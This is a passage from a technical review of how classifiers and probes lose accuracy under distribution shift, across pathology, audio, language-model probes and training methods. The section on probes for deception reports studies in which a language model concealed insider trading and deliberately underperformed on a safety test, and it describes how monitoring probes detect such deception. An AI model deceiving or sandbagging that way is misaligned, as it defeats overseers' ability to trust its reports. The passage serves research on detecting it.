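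CONCH and Hibou-L separate tumour from normal tissue equally well, so comparing their tissue accuracy alone would not reveal that their margins are at opposite ends of the range. Networks pretrained on slides seem to learn about hospitals as well as tissue. DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on ordinary images, was the worst of all the models at recognising tumours and at recognising the hospital, yet its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models.

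To test whether a low margin harms a classifier, Grisi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions on training sets in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly correlated, from no correlation to the hospital fully determining the tissue type. They kept the size of the training set and the share of each class and hospital constant. The experiment resembles the one Zech and colleagues ran on chest X-rays, except that it used frozen features.

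Models with higher margins lost less accuracy as the correlation grew. On balanced test data from the training hospitals, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). On data from new hospitals or cohorts, it was between 0.64 and 0.85. A classifier can fail at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, which may explain the weaker relation. Developers may not need the margin to rank models, because they can use how accurately a read-out identifies the hospital. On the lymph-node tiles, this accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin, so it gives almost the same order in reverse.

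In a second experiment, the researchers trained linear classifiers to separate cancer from benign tissue, using features of whole prostate biopsies from the Radboud and Karolinska medical centres. They tested the classifiers on 324 biopsies from a Middle Eastern collection. Even when hospital and diagnosis were uncorrelated in training, so that hospital offered no shortcut to the diagnosis, the classifier using Prov-GigaPath's features had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 54.8% on the new biopsies, where guessing gives 50%.

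Adding the correlation then lowered accuracy for most models. On average over the whole range of correlations, the Prov-GigaPath read-out lost 24.5% of its above-chance accuracy at the training centres, and one on features from a model called PRISM lost 7.8%. MOOZY lost the least, 6.5%, but its pretraining data included the public collection these biopsies came from.

### A new slide from the same hospital

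A classifier's accuracy can drop when it is tested on a patient it was not trained on. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) examined prostate cancer grading, where a difference of one grade can decide whether a patient needs treatment. The study fitted nearest-neighbour classifiers to frozen features from seven models, using nine Radboud slides, each from a different patient. Accuracy was between 71.5% and 79.6% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but between 47.2% and 59.7% when the classifiers were trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth.

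For four of the seven models, the lower score is less than two points above what a rule that always chose the most common grade would get. That grade makes up half of all patches, and the rule would average about 46% over the nine slides. The same-slide scores may be too high, since neighbouring patches of one biopsy resemble each other. With only nine slides, a different selection could also change the ranking of the models.

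HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, graded new slides best. Its features also identified the slide most clearly. A read-out from them picked the right slide out of nine for 90.3% of patches, compared with 81.0% for Virchow2, which tied for last in grading new slides. So a strong slide signature doesn't by itself mean poor transfer. The features also have to contain what the task needs, and HistoEncoder's narrower training may have helped with that.

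Researchers have had some success in weakening these signatures. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Among the neighbours that match a tile in either tissue type or hospital but not both, the index is the share that match in tissue type. Phikon-v2's features grouped by hospital before fine-tuning and by cancer afterwards, even though none of the hospitals in that comparison had supplied fine-tuning data. However, the ten models' average linear-probe score on a separate tile-classification benchmark barely changed, from 83.2 to 83.3, so it did not reflect the large change in how much the hospital influenced the features.

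Changing the extractor may not be necessary. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trained an adapter that removes hospital information from frozen features. Disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on new domains. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several frozen foundation models continued to perform well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

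### Sounds with misleading backgrounds

Researchers can control the shift exactly in audio because they can mix any sound with any background. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) presents a benchmark of 16,378 five-second clips, each with a foreground sound such as a cough and an unrelated background such as church bells. The background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, a typical difference in noisy everyday places.

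The classifier gets five labelled clips of each class and then labels test clips. In the matched condition, each class has the same backgrounds in the labelled clips and the test clips. In the misleading condition, a background that appeared with one class in the labelled clips can appear with another in the test clips. The foreground classes are the same in both conditions.

The table gives accuracy with matched and then misleading backgrounds for four large pretrained audio models, all frozen:

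| Read-out | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95.5% → 87.0% | 93.2% → 81.0% | 95.8% → 88.2% | 93.8% → 84.5% |
| Cosine | 95.3% → 86.6% | 94.4% → 82.1% | 96.4% → 87.3% | 94.9% → 84.5% |
| HELA-VFA | 94.8% → 81.2% | 93.6% → 75.0% | 93.7% → 76.5% | 94.7% → 80.1% |
| Proto-LP | 97.4% → 95.7% | 97.5% → 95.1% | 97.6% → 95.1% | 98.2% → 96.7% |

The read-outs' accuracies are within five percentage points of one another with matched backgrounds, but range from 75.0% to 96.7% with misleading ones. The error rate of a linear read-out on CLAP's features nearly triples, from 4.5% to 13.0%, when the backgrounds are misleading.

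Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that the losses occur because a background mostly changes the length of a clip's feature vector, not its direction. If so, the cosine read-out should be more robust, since it compares only angles and ignores length. With a small four-layer network, it reduced the loss from 12.7 points to 6.0. But on the large models it lost about ten points on average, slightly more than the linear read-out, so length can be only part of the explanation for those models.

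Proto-LP lost only about two points on average, but it has an advantage over most classifiers in use because it labels a whole batch of test clips together and passes labels between similar clips. This lets it learn from unlabelled examples with the new backgrounds. Each batch also contained the same number of clips from every class, which may make the task easier than it would be with a real recording. Accuracy also depends on good features. With features from a small network trained for the benchmark, Proto-LP lost only about three points, but its accuracy was 60.8% with matched backgrounds and 57.7% with misleading ones.

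More labelled examples made the classifier rely more on the shortcut. With five labelled clips per class instead of one, a linear read-out on the four-layer network improved from 60.1% to 75.8% accuracy with matched backgrounds and from 53.4% to 63.1% with misleading ones. Accuracy rose in both conditions, but the gap between them nearly doubled.

### Probes for false statements

A linear probe on a language model works much like one on an image network. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers (activations) for every token. Researchers record the activations from one layer on labelled texts and fit a logistic regression or similar classifier to predict the labels from them. The label might be whether a statement is true, whether the model's answer is deceptive, or whether a user's request is harmful. The language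 model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They left out one topic at a time, such as cities or animals, and tested on the missing topic. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, so the networks had learned something that carried over to new topics.

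In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that use a language model's internal activations to classify statements as true or false. Probes trained on statements without negation failed to generalise to negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A person who knows which plain statements are true can also judge their negations, so the probes must have relied on something other than truth alone.

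Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They model the activations as

activation = average + t·g + t·p·q

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and q are fixed directions. Moving along g always indicates truth, but moving along q indicates truth for plain statements and falsehood for negated ones.

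If every training statement is plain, p is always +1, and g and q are equally valid signs of truth. Suppose they are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5. The widest-margin probe uses their sum, g + q. A true plain statement scores 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, so the probe correctly classifies it as true. A true negated statement scores 1² − 1.5² = −1.25, so the probe misclassifies it as false, and it misclassifies every other negated statement too. This is the spurious correlation from the earlier SVM example, with q as the feature that reverses.

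The remedy is to balance the training data, as in last-layer retraining. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the probe has to use g. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea reached 94% accuracy on simple factual statements.

Classifiers generalise less well to new tasks than to new wording. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a language model's own answer was correct. The probes worked well on new questions from the same dataset. On other datasets they usually did better than chance, but a simpler method that uses only the probabilities the model gives its output tokens achieved most of that performance. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have several ways of encoding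 truthfulness, each tied to particular skills, and no universal one. That fits with the 94% result if simple factual statements all draw on the same skill.

### Probes for deception

Detecting deception is different from detecting false statements, because a false statement can be an honest mistake. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple material, such as responses from a model instructed to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

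The probe's AUROC on these new scenarios was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered an alarm, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. This is much better transfer than Orgad and colleagues found between tasks, possibly because the tests had more in common with the training data, since the model had a clear reason to deceive in both.

As in the earlier screening example, most of the probe's alarms would still be false if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the alarms would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

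*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, gave less favourable results. It collected lies and honest responses from four open-weight models in seven datasets. Existing detectors, including probes, systematically missed some types of lie, especially when nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. Strong results on a few deception scenarios therefore can't show that a probe detects deception in general.

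Probes for more visible properties of a text may transfer more easily. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could do serious harm. The probes generalised well to varied real-world data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task.

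### From short prompts to long ones

Google DeepMind ran into a different kind of shift when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The task is difficult even without a shift, because legitimate requests from security staff look very similar to harmful ones.

The team trained its probes mainly on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. Users also submit very long inputs, such as whole code repositories, and earlier probe designs did not generalise to these. Training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much and gave similar results.

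The difficulty comes at least partly from how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. An ordinary linear probe takes the average over all tokens, so a short harmful passage disappears in a long harmless text. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose total score is above zero. An alternative is to take the highest token score instead of the average. The last column shows the risk of that approach, assuming that each token of a harmless prompt has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of scoring above zero by accident:

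| Prompt length | Average score | Highest score | False alarm risk with highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +1.5 | +4 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.75 | +4 | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.98 | +4 | 10% |

The averaging probe detects the harmful passage only in the shortest prompt. The other probe detects it at any length but raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. A test on short prompts would not show either effect.

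Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. Attention probes learn which tokens to weight more heavily in the average, but they raised too many false alarms on long inputs. MultiMax probes use several sets of weights, take the highest token score for each set and add the results. They did better on long inputs than averaging probes. The team selected a design that slides a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window and takes the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage can still fill a window.

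The selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when given the prompt to classify, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

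The test was stricter than most, because every test set came from a different distribution than the training and validation data. The team chose each probe's threshold on validation data that contained no long inputs. It also trained many copies of each probe with different random seeds, and found that picking the copies with the best validation scores improved test scores. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with pixelated photographs, by contrast, the ordinary test score did not help in choosing among seeds. The validation data for the probes may have had more in common with the new inputs.

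Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as a better probe design. The training data included multi-turn conversations, for example, so the scores on new conversations don't show how a probe trained only on single prompts would handle that format.

### What the fields have in common

In all four fields, systems with nearly the same score on familiar data could differ greatly on new data. The document hybrid was less than two points behind GoogLeNet on RVL-CDIP but almost ten points behind on patent figures. Models that score near the maximum have little room to differ, so scores on familiar data may hide these differences even more as features improve.

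Adding varied examples to the read-out's training data, such as slides with different stains, negated statements or prompts in more formats, helped in several cases. Some of these examples are easier to get than others. A developer can negate a thousand sentences in an afternoon, and can mix cough recordings with new background sounds just as easily. Slides from another hospital require that hospital's cooperation and a pathologist's time, and developers can't collect them from hospitals that haven't yet bought the product.

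The fields also differ in where the problem arises. A pathology model's features contain the hospital's signature before anyone fits a read-out, so researchers there have worked on the features themselves. For long prompts, the language model may represent the harmful passage well, but averaging the activations then hides it, so combining the same activations differently can recover it. The audio results fall in between, because Proto-LP recovered most of the lost accuracy from unchanged features but needed unlabelled clips from the new condition to do so.

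## Which training methods improve accuracy under shift?

Adding varied examples to the training data helped in several of these fields, but developers can't always get such examples. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the training objective so that the same examples produce a classifier that loses less accuracy under shift. These objectives have helped most when the developer knows in advance which correlation may not hold in new data. Pretraining on broader data has produced larger gains, though some of them may arise because the pretraining data already included the test domains.

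### One read-out for every domain

A developer with data from several hospitals usually pools and shuffles it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that shuffling discards useful information, because a correlation that varies between the training domains is likely to vary at a new one too. Its method, known as IRM, keeps the domains separate and looks for features on which a single read-out is the best possible in every training domain. Write R_e for the average loss in domain e, Φ for the feature extractor and w for the read-out:

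minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises R_e( · ∘ Φ) in every training domain e

Solving this exactly would mean refitting a read-out for each domain at every step of training. The practical version adds a penalty instead:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole classifier and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the slope of the loss with respect to w isn't zero there, which adds a penalty. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

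The paper tested IRM on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. In log-odds, the evidence from shape is 1.10 in every domain, but the evidence from colour is 1.39 in the first training domain and 2.20 in the second. No single weight on colour is best in both training domains, so IRM's constraint favours shape.

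Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test domain, so IRM had removed most of the effect of colour without anyone specifying colour as the problem.

Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model that can have more. Some features in the model have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the averages of the others, the unstable features, change between domains. Rosenfeld et al. proved that linear IRM needs more training domains than there are unstable features.

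Suppose two unstable features average 1 and 3 for ill patients at one hospital, and 3 and 1 at another. Healthy patients have the same averages with a minus sign, and the spread is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features averages 4 for ill patients at both hospitals, so its best weight is the same at both, and IRM accepts it as invariant. If ill patients at a third hospital average −2 on both features, the sum will point to the wrong class there.

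Training on the third hospital as well would have revealed the problem. But the tumour slides in WILDS come from only three training hospitals, which by this theorem would be enough to rule out at most two unstable features. With too few domains, the solution with the lowest training loss always uses some unstable features, even with unlimited data from each domain.

More training domains may not help if the feature extractor is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the unstable features for inputs near the training domains and uses them everywhere else. Almost all training inputs are near the training domains, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different domain, the classifier makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input, and if the correlations reverse there, it is nearly always wrong. This shows that the objective allows such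 a classifier, but not that training would find it. The same results hold for several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between domains.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires the developer to name the groups that matter, such as each combination of bird and background in Waterbirds. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

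minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and R_g is the average loss in group g. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Under ERM those 56 images make up about 1% of the average loss, but under group DRO they determine the whole objective whenever their loss is the highest.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for training large networks on this objective. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network using the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The algorithm requires a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs.

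Group DRO's objective, which minimises the highest loss of any group, does little by itself for a large network. The network can fit every training example, so the loss of every group is already close to zero. On the blond-hair task with celebrity photographs, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst test group under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, neither method could fit the training set perfectly. ERM then lost accuracy on the rare group and scored 37.8%, while group DRO scored 86.7%.

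Small groups also tend to show a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, they compared group DRO with ERM and with a simpler method that samples every group equally often:

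| Task | Worst group: ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Average: ERM → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| Blond hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling gave most of the improvement. On the sentence task it did worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group at the expense of others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's weight relative to the others once that group's loss has fallen.

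The method can act only on labelled groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with at least two groups contains one for which, if it is omitted, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

Omitting some group labels isn't always harmful. When group DRO was trained on online comments with labels for only one demographic attribute at a time, its worst accuracy over all the groups was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ERM. Perhaps a model that relies less on mentions of one group also relies less on mentions of the others.

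### A fair comparison with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, often tested with different networks and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. The first version covered nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

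Choosing among the 20 combinations is itself a problem, since the developer has no data from the new domain. DomainBed compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain will be similar.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each training domain held out in turn, and picks the settings with the best average on the held-out ones. This assumes that the new domain comes from the same population of domains.
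- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled examples from the new domain itself, which a developer wouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only to show what better selection might achieve.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the methods. Group DRO treats each domain as a group here, and the last three methods align features across domains in different ways.

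| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN (adversarial) | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

None of the nine methods beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where the paper compares them (85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, for example). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that other methods might improve with the same changes, so the result doesn't refute the earlier work.

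IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM. IRM's inventors designed Colored MNIST to show the method's strengths, but even there its advantage disappeared when the settings were chosen by training-domain validation (51.8% against 52.0%) rather than with labelled data from the test domain.

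The rule for choosing a method's settings could matter more than the method itself. On camera-trap photographs, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with test-domain validation, while all nine methods were within 3.2 points of one another under training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its inventors also say how to choose its settings. Training-domain validation did better overall than leaving out one domain at a time, but for ERM about four fifths of that difference comes from Colored MNIST.

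DomainBed later grew to 14 methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's own protocol, warning that information about the test domain may leak into the comparison. It also points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights. For instance, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many photographs, even when photographs are the "unseen" domain.

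Salaudeen and colleagues argue that ERM ranks so high because most of these datasets don't contain shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. The results on Colored MNIST are consistent with that, since the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test domain and IRM can do much better than ERM. But IRM needed data from the test domain to do so, and better benchmarks wouldn't give developers that data.

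Some later methods have beaten ERM on DomainBed's datasets. SWAD, which Cha, Chun and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the network's weights over many steps of a single training run, and doesn't require domain labels or a theory of which features are stable. Its mean accuracy on five of the datasets was 66.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM in the same study.

A few unlabelled examples from the target domain can also help. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on the celebrity photographs and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Most of the competing methods generalised poorly on these tests, and some did worse than ERM. Many of them align features between the source and target domains, and on Waterbirds the aligned features can be those of the background instead of the bird.

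### Broader training data

The largest improvements on shifted versions of ImageNet came from changing the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest phrase.

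The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's own labels. CLIP scored much higher on shifted images: 70.1% against 64.3% on ImageNetV2, 72.3% against 32.6% on ObjectNet, and 88.9% against 37.7% on art and cartoons. It therefore has much higher effective robustness. But CLIP was also the larger model, and its use of text was new, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

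In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr captions for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on these captions were no more robust than models trained on the usual labels for the same photographs. They found that the more diverse distribution of training images was the main cause, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Taori and colleagues similarly found that more data doesn't help unless it is also more varied.

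Diverse training data might help by teaching a model features that carry over to new domains, or simply by including the test domains. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of test images. The median overlap across 35 datasets was about 2%, and overlap changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of them. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a training set can contain thousands of sketches of dogs without containing any of the test sketches.

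Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well under shift mainly because its training data includes close matches to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024), they removed images from a public web collection until its most similar images were no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall, so close matches couldn't be the main explanation.

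*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) then removed whole domains, sorting web images into natural photographs and renditions such as paintings and drawings, and training CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's accuracy on them depends on having seen other renditions in training. The two results are compatible, because the first experiment left many less similar drawings in the training set. Either explanation is encouraging for a developer whose inputs resemble something on the web, but which one is right matters a great deal for images from a new type of medical scanner.

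Fine-tuning on varied examples can improve accuracy under shift but reduce it on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples of misleading cues and tested them on types of cue absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on these new types rose as the fine-tuning data covered more types, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell. The models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

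### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but reduces much of its advantage on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022). It fine-tunes the model in the usual way and then takes a weighted average of each parameter before and after:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

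With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. A parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4 at α = 0.5. The result is a single network of the same size, so it costs no more to run. These are the accuracies for a large CLIP model:

| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
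| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Sketches | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The averaged model is more accurate than the original and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. Its mean accuracy on the five shifted sets is 76.9%, compared with 73.4% for the original and 68.6% for the fine-tuned model. Averaging the weights of two networks need not give a useful network. It seems to work here because fine-tuning started from the original model and stayed close enough to it that networks with weights between the two are also accurate. The two models also make different errors, as the members of an ensemble do.

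Kumar and colleagues recommend probing before fine-tuning, which is meant to prevent damage to the features during training. WiSE-FT partly reverses that damage afterwards. Both methods rely on an original model that is good on the new domain. Developers using WiSE-FT still have to choose α without target data, though the best value for this model gave a mean only 0.7 points higher than α = 0.5.

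### Generative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far mostly learn P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), what inputs from each class look like, and chooses the class that makes the input most probable, after allowing for how common each class is. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this makes shortcuts less of a problem. A network that learns P(y | x) can bring its loss on most Waterbirds images close to zero by using the background alone, but a network that models the whole image has to account for the bird as well.

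The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It adds random noise to an image, predicts the noise once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest average error. The text classifier uses a small language model that starts each passage with a token for its class. It tries every class token and picks the one that makes the text most probable.

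All the models below started from random weights, and the team chose their settings by ID accuracy, without using group labels. The new-data column gives accuracy at a new hospital for the tumour slides and worst-group accuracy for the other tasks:

| Task | ID: ERM → generative | New data: ERM → generative | Best other method, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% → 96.8% | 32.2% → 79.4% | 32.9% |
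| Blond hair | 92.4% → 91.2% | 50.5% → 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Tumour slides | 95.2% → 98.3% | 78.3% → 90.8% | 78.3% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% → 62.8% | 27.5% → 35.8% | 31.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% → 79.8% | 53.3% → 61.4% | 58.1% |

The generative classifiers scored highest on new data in all five tasks, but their gains varied. For blond hair, balancing the classes did almost as well and gave higher in-distribution accuracy (94.1%). For online comments, the generative classifier gained eight points on the worst group but lost nearly eleven points of in-distribution accuracy, which many developers would find too large a loss.

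On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the others when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against in-distribution accuracy, so their advantage on shifted data was about what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. They were more accurate than that line predicts, which is called effective robustness, on the blond-hair and online-comment datasets, and possibly on the tumour slides, where the results were noisy.

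Li and colleagues tested two other explanations for the generative classifier's advantage. The first was model size, since the image generator had 395 million parameters and the standard ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better. The second was that modelling the text teaches the network better features in general. To test this, they trained networks of the same design on the online comments to predict both the text and the label. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for networks that predicted only the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. The advantage therefore seems to come from modelling the input separately for each class.

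In one simulation, whether a generative classifier helped depended on how much the core feature varied within each class. The core feature averaged +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining features were noise. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Generative classifiers put more weight on features that vary little within a class, and these aren't always the core features.

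Diffusion classifiers are also slow. With 60 classes and 100 samples of noise per class, a diffusion classifier has to run its network 6,000 times to classify one image. Li and colleagues say such classifiers require an impractical amount of computation.

Pretraining may matter more than the choice between the two approaches. The generative classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, far above ERM trained from random weights but well below the 91.4% that group DRO reached with a pretrained network and group labels.

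### Correcting errors without group labels

A cheaper method from 2026 also does without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues call it MARLA, and it adds a small correction to a network that has already been through ordinary training:

1. Record the probability p that the network gives to the correct class for each example in a held-out fifth of the training data.
2. Give each of these examples a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), so that the ones the network handles badly count most.
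3. Find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that can use only those directions.

The second step resembles automatic feature reweighting, but that method refits the whole read-out. Restricting which directions the correction can use in the last step raised worst-group accuracy from 82.0% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.4% to 75.3% on chest X-rays.

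When no group information was used in training or tuning, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Its 90.1% on Waterbirds isn't directly comparable with the generative classifier's 79.4%, because MARLA started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The ERM baseline was 69.1% for MARLA and 32.2% for the generative classifier.

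The gains were uneven here too. On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. On records of heart patients, ERM already scored 93.3% on the worst group and MARLA scored 94.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Two older methods that give more weight to difficult examples did far worse than ERM on those records, at 67.2% and 52.7%, so a robustness method can reduce accuracy where ERM has no serious weakness.

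MARLA can correct only errors that occur in the held-out data. Like automatic feature reweighting, it depends on features that already contain the core information, and it gives mislabelled examples large weights.

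## Can accuracy on new data be predicted without labels?

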